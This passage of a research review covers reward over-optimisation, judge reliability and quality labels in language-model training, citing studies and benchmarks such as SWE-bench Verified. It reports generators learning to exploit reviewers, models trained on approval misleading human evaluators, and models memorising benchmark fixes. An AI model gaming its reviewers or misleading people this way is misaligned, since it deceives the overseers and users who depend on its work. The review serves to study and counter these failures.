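More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain for a simplified model:

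gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new task. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reviewer's errors. Doubling the limit requires raising the amount of relevant data to roughly its fourth power, for example from 100 answers to 100 million.

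Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, showed similarly slow growth. With the smallest reward models, the experiments could not distinguish the predicted formula from a plain logarithm. Aouad and colleagues tested how far a reviewer can guide the selection or reweighting of existing answers. They did not train a generator, so their results do not show what happens over a long training run.

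Overoptimization also occurs in methods that drop the separate reward model and train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality.

### Retraining the reviewer alongside the generator

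If a fixed reviewer has fixed blind spots, one response is to update it as the generator changes. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tried this on creative writing and research reports in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. In each round, they trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to write feedback that the current generator could use, then trained the generator to prefer its revised answers to its first ones. This raised an 8-billion-parameter generator's score on WritingBench from 72.3 to 76.7 out of 100 and worked better than training the critic once and freezing it.

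A critic needs to be right, but its critiques also need to suit the generator. When Kim and colleagues replaced a small critic with a larger one, the critiques looked better to a judge, but on average the same generator improved little more than it had with the small critic. A critique that is too hard for the generator to use early in training may become useful later, while a critique of a mistake it no longer makes is redundant.

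However, a model judge decided which critiques to reward, and this judge stayed fixed while the generator changed. The training therefore still relied on a fixed reviewer, which was now the judge instead of the critic. If the judge overrates some kind of writing, both the critic and the generator can learn to produce it. Models also scored the final tests, so the study is good evidence that retraining the critic raises scores given by models, but weak evidence that it prevents over-optimisation.

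Retraining is safer when something outside the two models decides what is correct. *V_1* (2026) trained a generator and a verifier together on programming problems with known tests. The generator was rewarded for passing the tests, and the verifier for agreeing with their results. First-pass accuracy was higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Even with the tests, the generator could drift into writing obviously bad programs that the verifier earned easy rewards for rejecting. To prevent this, the researchers trained the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

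Outside judgments can also correct a reviewer without replacing it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some of the generator's responses and using the true labels to adjust the training. In simple simulated decision problems, this reduced the number of accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a learned reviewer of reasoning steps only where an exact check of the final answer provides no training signal, such as when every attempt fails. When the learned reviewer was the only source of reward, the scores it gave rose rapidly while the number of correct answers hardly changed. *VeriGate* reduced this gap between scores and correctness, but the test problems were so hard that correct answers remained rare with both methods. The result therefore shows that the generator exploited the reviewer less, but not that it became better at solving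 problems.

### Judges that reason before they score

A reviewer that reasons before giving a verdict should be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, usually after being trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then used each small judge to train three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had the gold judge score the generators' answers to 1,000 new requests.

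When the judges did not reason, most generators eventually earned nearly the highest possible score from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell in every case.

Generators trained with the reasoning judges that had imitated the gold judge kept scoring higher with the gold judge, especially after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The experiment used these scores to measure success, but when Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from one of the best-scoring generators, they found that it had learned a way of writing that earned high scores without doing what the user had asked. The gold judge still missed this pattern after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

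Ordinary tests of the judges showed no sign of this. The table shows how well several judges agreed with the gold judge before anyone used them in training, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
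| The same, with the gold judge's written criteria | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 4 billion, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Fell late in training |
| 4 billion, reasoning with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, yet training with them produced opposite curves. A test on existing answers measures how a judge handles the mistakes that generators already make, but not the new ones that training searches for.

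Although the gold judge scored nothing during training, it was not independent, because the small judge had learned to imitate its reasoning. Any weakness the generator found in the small judge was probably present in the gold judge too. The problem also appeared with a judge that had no role in the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the same 8-billion-parameter generator won about 90% of the creative writing comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 did. GPT-4.1 is another OpenAI model, so it may share weaknesses with gpt-oss-120b, and the other two generators did not do as well on this test. Even so, a high score from an outside model is not enough to show that training has worked, and someone should read the answers.

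This result also suggests that over-optimisation may begin before the gold scores in the earlier curves show it. An experiment that treats a large model as the truth can detect only errors that the large model does not share with the training reviewer.

### Keeping a second reviewer out of training

A reviewer kept out of training can be valuable if its judgments differ enough from those of the reviewer used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. A verifier rewarded each answer according to a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which took no part in training, checked the verdicts.

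Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that the weak verifier's own score did not show.

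The panel's judgments also showed that a better verifier could not fix gaps in the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong medical verifier to those of the untrained model on 86% of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, and little to errors or padding. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. A held-out reviewer that uses the same instructions as the training reviewer will miss anything those instructions leave out.

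Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second reviewer. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The measure could help a developer judge when further training has stopped teaching the model its reviewer's standards, but not whether those standards are good.

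These results support using a second reviewer to monitor training and decide when to stop, though each setting had only one training run and the panel consisted of models. The study by Liu and colleagues shows how this safeguard can fail when the reviewers are too similar. Keeping the training reviewer separate from the one given to programmers, as OpenAI does, follows the same logic. But if developers repeatedly pick the training run that the held-out reviewer scores highest, they are optimising against that reviewer too, though much less strongly than if they used it to reward every answer.

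### Training on the model's own majority answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers. Its performance rose to about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on the true answers, then collapsed after 400 to 600 steps. The reward for agreeing with the majority jumped just as accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen what looked like a sudden improvement.

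He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a different group from the one behind *Self-Distillation Zero*, worked out what this reward does on a single question. Let p be the share of the model's answers that match the majority. A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant:

new p / (1 − new p) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. If β is 1 and 40% of answers match the majority, that share grows to 64%, 83% and 93% over three full updates. Real training steps are smaller but move in the same direction. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

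Experiments on single questions fit this account. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 mathematics problems separately, rewarding it for confidence, its usual answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right on only three. On the others, the training made the model surer of the answer it already preferred. They also compared five ways for a model to reward itself. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps.

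A model can end up giving the same answer to every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces this collapse to changes that affect every question at once, such as a general preference for one number. Sharpening the model's answer to each question separately does not explain it. A shared preference earns more reward than a change that helps with only one question, because it is rewarded on all of them. In the experiments, removing the shared direction of change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The risk also grew with the number of training questions. He et al. saw the same pattern, with training staying stable on 128 or fewer problems but not on 512 or more.

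Wrong labels do not always do harm, though. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong, and it still improved on other competition problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) proposes that majority votes can replace true answers when the errors across a batch of questions do not push the model in a common direction, because scattered errors may largely cancel out while consistent ones build up. For the same reason, a reviewer's blind spots matter more than its occasional mistakes.

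Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. A labelled sample of 1% of the training problems, or about 170, was enough to show when to stop training. Accuracy on several other tests peaked at about the same time, so the choice of sample mattered little. Training on the easiest third of the problems greatly delayed the collapse. Taking the majority answers from a frozen copy of the original model also kept training stable, with about the same accuracy.

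In *V_1*, the reviewer could safely change with the generator because the tests checked both for correctness. Self-training has no such check, so freezing the reviewer is safer. The evidence for these remedies comes from one 7-billion-parameter model working on mathematics, where answers are easy to compare. Stopping early has the strongest support, but it requires some true labels.

### People as the reviewer

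Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval could make people worse at reviewing its work. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model on an automatic reward that imitates people's judgments. The model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers, and in a separate task it wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could write and run their own tests.

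The table shows how often people accepted wrong work before and after the generator's training, counting only questions that both versions of the generator got wrong.

| Task | Reward in training | Before | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Imitated judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Story questions | Imitated preferences from a public chat site | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
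| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the generators' accuracy hardly changed. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained model's work as on the original's, so lack of effort does not explain their extra mistakes. Wen and colleagues also trained generators on true correctness instead. These generators became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

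*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, cast doubt on the size of the effect. They examined the original code and found that the reward model for the story questions never received the story. The generator received only a short opening passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain the answer. The generator therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded.

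Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the chat-site preferences, using a newer model and showing both sides the full story. This time, as the reward rose, accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened texts, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault, since the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

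Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. But the original figures now mostly show what can happen when neither the generator nor its reviewer has the facts it needs, so they are a poor estimate of what well-run training does to human reviewers. The lesson still matters for teams that train on quick ratings, because a person who approves a research summary without opening its sources lacks the facts needed to judge it, much like that reward model.

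### Rewarding work that is easy to check

Wen and colleagues also found that wrong programs became more complex and harder to read after training, so reviewers had to rely more on their own tests. The software limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, so this finding is also uncertain. Still, it shows that rewarding approval does not necessarily produce work that people can check.

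One reply is to reward checkability directly. For the shop's discount code, training could reward a program only if it works, and add a bonus if a reviewer correctly accepts it within two minutes. A wrong program would earn nothing, however convincing it looked. This condition is essential because a system rewarded for easy verdicts can drift towards obviously bad work, as the safeguard in *V_1* shows.

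Such a reward needs true answers during training, so the generator would have to learn to produce checkable work on tasks with known answers and carry that over to other tasks. DeepSeek's reward for an accurate written self-assessment is a partial example, since it encourages the generator to point out faults that a reviewer might miss, but it doesn't reward a clearer proof. None of these experiments measured whether a direct reward for checkability helps people catch more errors, or how much it reduces accuracy, so this reply has much weaker support than stopping early or monitoring training with an independent reviewer.

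## Measurements of how reliable quality labels are

Most safeguards against over-optimisation depend on someone knowing which answers are right. Quality labels record that knowledge. A developer who wants to train a model until it no longer needs a separate review pass uses these labels to train the reviewer, to train the generator, and to test whether the generator's first answers are now good enough. If the same people or programs supply the labels each time, their mistakes may never be noticed. For example, if they prefer long research summaries to accurate ones, the reviewer learns to favour length, the generator learns to write longer summaries, and the final test shows an improvement even if the summaries are no more accurate.

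Scattered mistakes do a different kind of damage, because they make a test less sensitive. Suppose a share e of right-or-wrong labels is mistaken, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the model's own. If the model's true accuracy is a, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × a

In the example of the 1,000 drafts, review and perfect repair raised accuracy from 90% to 96%. If 5% of a test's labels were wrong, the measured gain would be 5.4 points instead of 6, and if 30% were wrong, it would be only 2.4. A gain that small is easy to miss, so a developer with poor labels may wrongly conclude that first answers are as good as reviewed ones.

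### Random disagreement and shared bias

Collecting more labels for each answer can correct scattered mistakes. If each reviewer judges an answer correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of nine reviewers is right 90% of the time and the majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. But suppose one answer in ten misleads every reviewer in the same way, perhaps with a confident claim about a source that none of them opens. The majority of nine is then right only 81% of the time, and adding reviewers cannot raise that above 90%.

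Researchers often have no better labels to compare with, so they measure how often two reviewers agree. If each reviewer is right with probability a and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

By this formula, 68% agreement means each reviewer is right 80% of the time. But two reviewers who always pick the longer summary will agree every time, even if length is unrelated to quality. High agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the reviewers are unlikely to share the same mistakes.

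### Proofs and software tests

Exact checkers such as Coq give the best labels, because the validity of a proof they accept needs no further check. Software tests are next best. A well-built test gives the same result every time, so it has almost no random error. However, it checks only what its author thought of, so it misses the same kinds of faults in every program it grades.

Such labels can be far from the truth even after careful checking, as SWE-bench Verified shows. This set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects was for a time a standard measure of AI coding ability. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests grade its changes. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older problems and removing those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Epoch AI, a research group, earlier estimated that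 5% to 10% of the remaining problems were faulty (*SWE-bench Verified*), and by September 2026 it had marked the whole benchmark as flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI chose problems that were likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, well above Epoch AI's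 estimate.

According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the best model had nevertheless scored 97.0% by September 2026. If that model attempted all 500 problems, it failed only about 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. The most likely explanation is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the original repairs or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2, for example, recalled from a project's release notes the name of a setting that the tests required but the problem description did not mention. A developer who dropped review because of such scores would be relying partly on the model's memory of published repairs, which will not help it with new code.

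OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. After model agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Human engineers, five to a task, counted 249 broken tasks. The two methods differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers selected as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

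Tests that check too little are especially harmful in training, because they reward incomplete work and the generator learns to leave out whatever they don't check. Overly strict tests reject good work, which wastes an example or teaches the generator a pointless habit.

Benchmark makers can fix some of these problems. Scale, which runs a SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard, released a validated set of 642 tasks in September 2026, according to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

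### When people judge the same code

Tests usually check what a program does, but a project's maintainers also care whether they can read and extend the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgments. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI agents. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The reviewers did not know who had written each change.

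The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although every one had already passed a real review. They rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. Some of it may also have come from the artificial setting, because the problems were old and the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks.

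METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 50%. Even after adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. Still, it shows that quality labels can differ greatly depending on whether they come from tests or maintainers.

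The adjustment can correct an average, but it can't show which individual changes the maintainers misjudged. A developer training a model on these verdicts would need several reviews of each change to reduce the random errors. Running a test more than once adds no information, and the test can't show whether the code is readable.

### Defined errors and sound designs

Experts can define some research errors in advance. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) listed types of errors found in public policy studies and measured how many errors automated reviewers could detect. Early reasoning models found about 30%. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to find 99%, in the part of the test with a single error to detect. This suggests that models can now find most errors of a known type, though the figure does not count false alarms, which the researchers measured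 separately with an earlier model.

Deciding whether a whole study is well designed seems to be much harder. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Ho and colleagues removed the results and kept the hypothesis and the planned experiments. The conference's reviewers had scored each paper for soundness, and the dataset includes only papers on which they largely agreed and whose scores were not middling. Ho and colleagues labelled 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound.

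Twelve models then judged the proposals. With ordinary instructions, they accepted 74.0% of the unsound ones on average. Ho and colleagues also tried stricter instructions to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of accepted proposals that were sound. If every proposal were accepted, that share would be 58%.

| Model and instructions | Unsound proposals accepted | Sound proposals accepted | Sound share of those accepted |
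|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 74.0% | 91.8% | 63% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 35.4% | 74.6% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 71.8% | 97.2% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% | 77% |

The strict instructions mostly made the models harsher without making them better judges. On average, the models classified 59% of proposals correctly with ordinary instructions and 58% with strict ones, weighting the sound and unsound groups equally. GPT-5.4 rejected everything. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, so the best instructions depend on the model. A team that asks a reviewer to be tougher needs labelled examples of good work as well as bad to see how much good work the reviewer now rejects.

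The labels come from the conference's reviewers, who read complete papers and may have marked some down for faults that appeared only in the results. No reviewer could have found those faults in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results, with one researcher per proposal. The models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The models' leniency is therefore real, but its size depends on who supplies the labels.

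### Choosing between research proposals

A sound study may still not be worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people and models can choose between proposals for AI safety research, where no program or experiment can settle in advance which proposal is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. It had derived most of the questions from researchers' real proposals. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, then scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

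Four researchers scored the three proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. To test a label, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Researchers in the same pair may agree only because one persuaded the other.

| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
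|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement. Agreement was clearly higher only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, and higher still when the two scores were also far apart. This last result is very uncertain because it rests on fewer than 20 comparisons.

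A model sorted the disagreements by cause, using transcripts of the discussions. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Another 9% arose because someone did not know of relevant earlier work. More careful reading or better information could resolve these. But 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. An experiment might settle some of the disputed expectations, but it cannot settle how much novelty is worth. Averaging the scores of people who disagree about that gives a compromise that some of them would reject.

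For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept preferences with strong confidence after discussion and a gap of at least 2 points. They included comparisons between proposals written for different questions to have enough pairs, and limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimated human accuracy at 77%, using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposal with the original researcher. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, accuracy was 83%.

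The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, narrowly above chance. The other 18 were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the same model that found 99% of the errors in policy research. So a model can be excellent at finding defined errors but almost unable to predict which of two proposals experts will prefer.

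Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models of the time on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests therefore does not seem to imply this kind of judgment. The lowest-scoring model got about 41%.

A score below chance may be bad luck, since the margin of error on 92 pairs is about 10 points either way, and larger here because the same proposals appear repeatedly. It may also mean that a model consistently follows the wrong standard, as Fable 5 showed signs of doing. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to reward a proposal just for answering its question closely, but the models' explanations often relied on how well each proposal fitted the question.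 Hiding the question improved the models' results on these pairs by 17 points.

Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Averaging over both orders removes most of that error, but it doesn't reduce the preference for close answers, because that preference is the same every time the model judges the pair.

If the labels and the other researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, their 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. A model with perfect judgment would then score 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. If the ten researchers shared a prejudice or followed the same fashion, the agreement would overstate their accuracy, and a model with better judgment could lose marks for disagreeing with them.

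The benchmark also contains only the clearest choices. People agreed on those 77% of the time, but only 53% of the time across all the choices they made before discussion. A team deciding between two reasonable proposals will usually face the kind of choice that the filters removed. People also had an advantage in the comparison because they talked to a colleague, while each model judged alone. But they had only about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it, so the comparison shows neither people nor models at their best.

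### Labels from journals and citations

Wu and Raghunathan's verifier learned from an answer key in mathematics, but research proposals have no answer key. Universities and journals do keep long records of which work they valued. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on these records in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. Each example paired a short description of a study's research question and theory with one of four levels, based on the standing of the journal that published the study. The descriptions left out the methods, results, authors and journal.

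The test in management research used 120 new descriptions, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. Eleven leading models averaged 31.1% accuracy. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties. A small model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 4,479 published studies, reached 59.2%. In seven other social sciences, the best trained model for each field scored between 55.0% and 85.5%.

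Using a journal's reputation as a quality label makes good use of the difference between random error, which averaging reduces, and shared error, which it doesn't. Individual reviewers in management hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two human panels in the study scored between 0.03 and 0.05. With only about three expert ratings for each description, a majority vote could not remove much of that noise. A journal's reputation reflects thousands of decisions over many years, so most of the random errors can cancel out.

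Shared preferences remain, though. If the leading journals favour certain theories or fashionable subjects, a trained model will learn to favour them too. Gong and colleagues argue that the models found a real signal, partly because agreement among several kinds of model was 0.50 to 0.60 on the same scale, far higher than among the human experts. This is good evidence that the training data contain a pattern, but models trained on the same labels would also agree if that pattern were a prejudice.

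The test also favoured the trained model over the experts. The model was trained to predict a journal's level from thousands of short descriptions, while the experts had to judge ideas without the methods and results they normally see. A modest idea can get into a leading journal because the experiment was brilliant, and an expert who rates the idea as modest will be marked wrong. Every description came from a published study, so the test contained no ideas that every journal had rejected. Gong and colleagues call the journal's level a proxy for evaluation in the field, not a measure of true quality.

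Sorting submissions for a journal is a more modest use that looks promising. The trained models' confidence was higher when they were right, and their most confident predictions were much more accurate than the rest, so a journal could send the uncertain submissions to people. Using the same model to reward a generator would be riskier, since the generator could learn to imitate the subjects and vocabulary of leading journals.

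Citations are another plentiful record. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge model trained to tell, from the titles and abstracts of two papers, which one attracted relatively more citations. The judge supplies the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. Like a journal's reputation, a citation count combines many separate decisions, so one reader's whim hardly affects it.

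Gong and colleagues object that citations accumulate over years and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. A reviewer deciding whether an idea deserves attention has no such information. During training, the generator may also learn to write a kind of abstract that the judge overrates. Citations to its new ideas would take years to reveal the mistake, and by then the developer may have trained several more generators with the same judge.

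### Making a few expert judgments go further

Experts can rate a critique much faster than they can write out the reasoning behind a good one. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* therefore uses expert ratings to train a reviewer for philosophy and AI safety strategy, where arguments rarely have a checkable answer. The researchers took Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and trained it on a few hundred rated critiques to score each one without reasoning first.

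Experts' ratings are uncertain, and the training allowed for this. If an expert's rating corresponded to a 7 on the model's scale of 0 to 9, the model received some credit for putting probability on 6 or 8 and almost none for 1. On critiques it had not seen, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one group of test critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless, the untrained model gave very high scores to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. After training, it gave none of them very high scores. The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. The researchers note another possible cause, which is that other models had helped to select the model-written critiques for the dataset, so the bad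 ones that remained were partly those that models tend to overrate.

The gains persisted when the researchers had the critiques reworded, which suggests that the judge had not simply memorised phrases. This is encouraging evidence that a small number of expert ratings can bring out an ability the model already has. But the judge has also learned its experts' beliefs about philosophy, and more ratings from the same experts would only teach it those beliefs more exactly. The researchers have not used the judge to train a generator, and they expect that a generator would find many ways to exploit it.

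Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained generators and measured how many expert judgments the training needed. The generator, a small model, wrote stories or plans for safety experiments, and another copy of the model, the proxy reviewer, scored them. An expert occasionally wrote detailed feedback on a sample of the work. The researchers trained the proxy to reproduce that feedback, trained the generator further with the improved proxy, and repeated the cycle.

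They compared the results with those of a generator that the expert had scored throughout. On stories, the proxy achieved about 80% of that generator's improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments, and all of it with 3 times fewer. On experiment plans, it achieved the full improvement with 10 times fewer. Changing only the proxy's instructions in response to the feedback took fewer resources but recovered at most 35% of the improvement. A proxy that learned only from the expert's scores, without the written comments, was easier for the generator to exploit.

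The published ratios suggest that constant expert scoring of the stories took about 150,000 judgments, so even with these large savings, a twentieth of that is still about 7,500. At ten minutes each, those would take one person about seven months of full-time work.

In these experiments, though, the expert was a stronger model, not a person. Its scores for the same story typically varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100, whereas TASTE's researchers initially agreed no more often than chance. Human experts would probably have to judge each piece of work several times, which could use up much of the saving in expert judgments. The same expert model also measured the final improvement, much as the gold judge did in Liu and colleagues' study, so stories that exploited its weaknesses would count as successes. The experiments show how little expert judging a proxy needs to learn an expert's standards,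 but they cannot show whether those standards are good.

In another approach, the reviewer only has to point to a step worth reconsidering, which a weak model may be able to do even when it cannot tell whether the answer is right. A stronger generator can then use its own knowledge to revise the answer, and distillation can train it to give the revised answer at once. Experiments on reasoning and alignment tests found that weak critics can improve stronger models in this way. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the critiques, so the training included a filter to remove poor ones.

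Whoever runs the filter needs some way to tell whether a critique helped, even though the weak critic doesn't need to be able to judge the final answer. For math problems with known answers, a developer can keep the critiques that turned wrong answers into right ones. For research proposals, someone has to compare the proposal before and after revision, and the two versions will usually be closer in quality than the clear-cut pairs that the filters in TASTE selected.

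## Deployed systems: what happens where AI work is checked in practice

Companies that train the strongest models pay for both writing and checking, so they would save a lot of money by dropping separate reviews. OpenAI has still kept its code reviewer and has published unusually detailed figures on how programmers respond to it.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

The reviewer grew out of work on CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how people inserted bugs into the code and wrote comments as if they had found them, so the training examples had known faults. People who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help wrote critiques that a second person preferred to those of unaided reviewers more than 60% of the time. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

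CriticGPT reviewed short answers, but a change to a large program can break something in a file it doesn't touch. The newer reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe can therefore search the whole codebase and run programs. With these abilities, GPT-5 found more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines, and special training improved it further. By October 2025, the system was reviewing every change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

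The same underlying model, Codex, writes and reviews code as separate tasks. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

If each flagged change received one comment, authors would revise about 17 of every 100 Codex changes because of the review. OpenAI had already used automated checks to train the generator, so a separate review still had some use after that training. However, a revision doesn't prove that the code had a bug, since an author may accept a harmless suggestion to save time.

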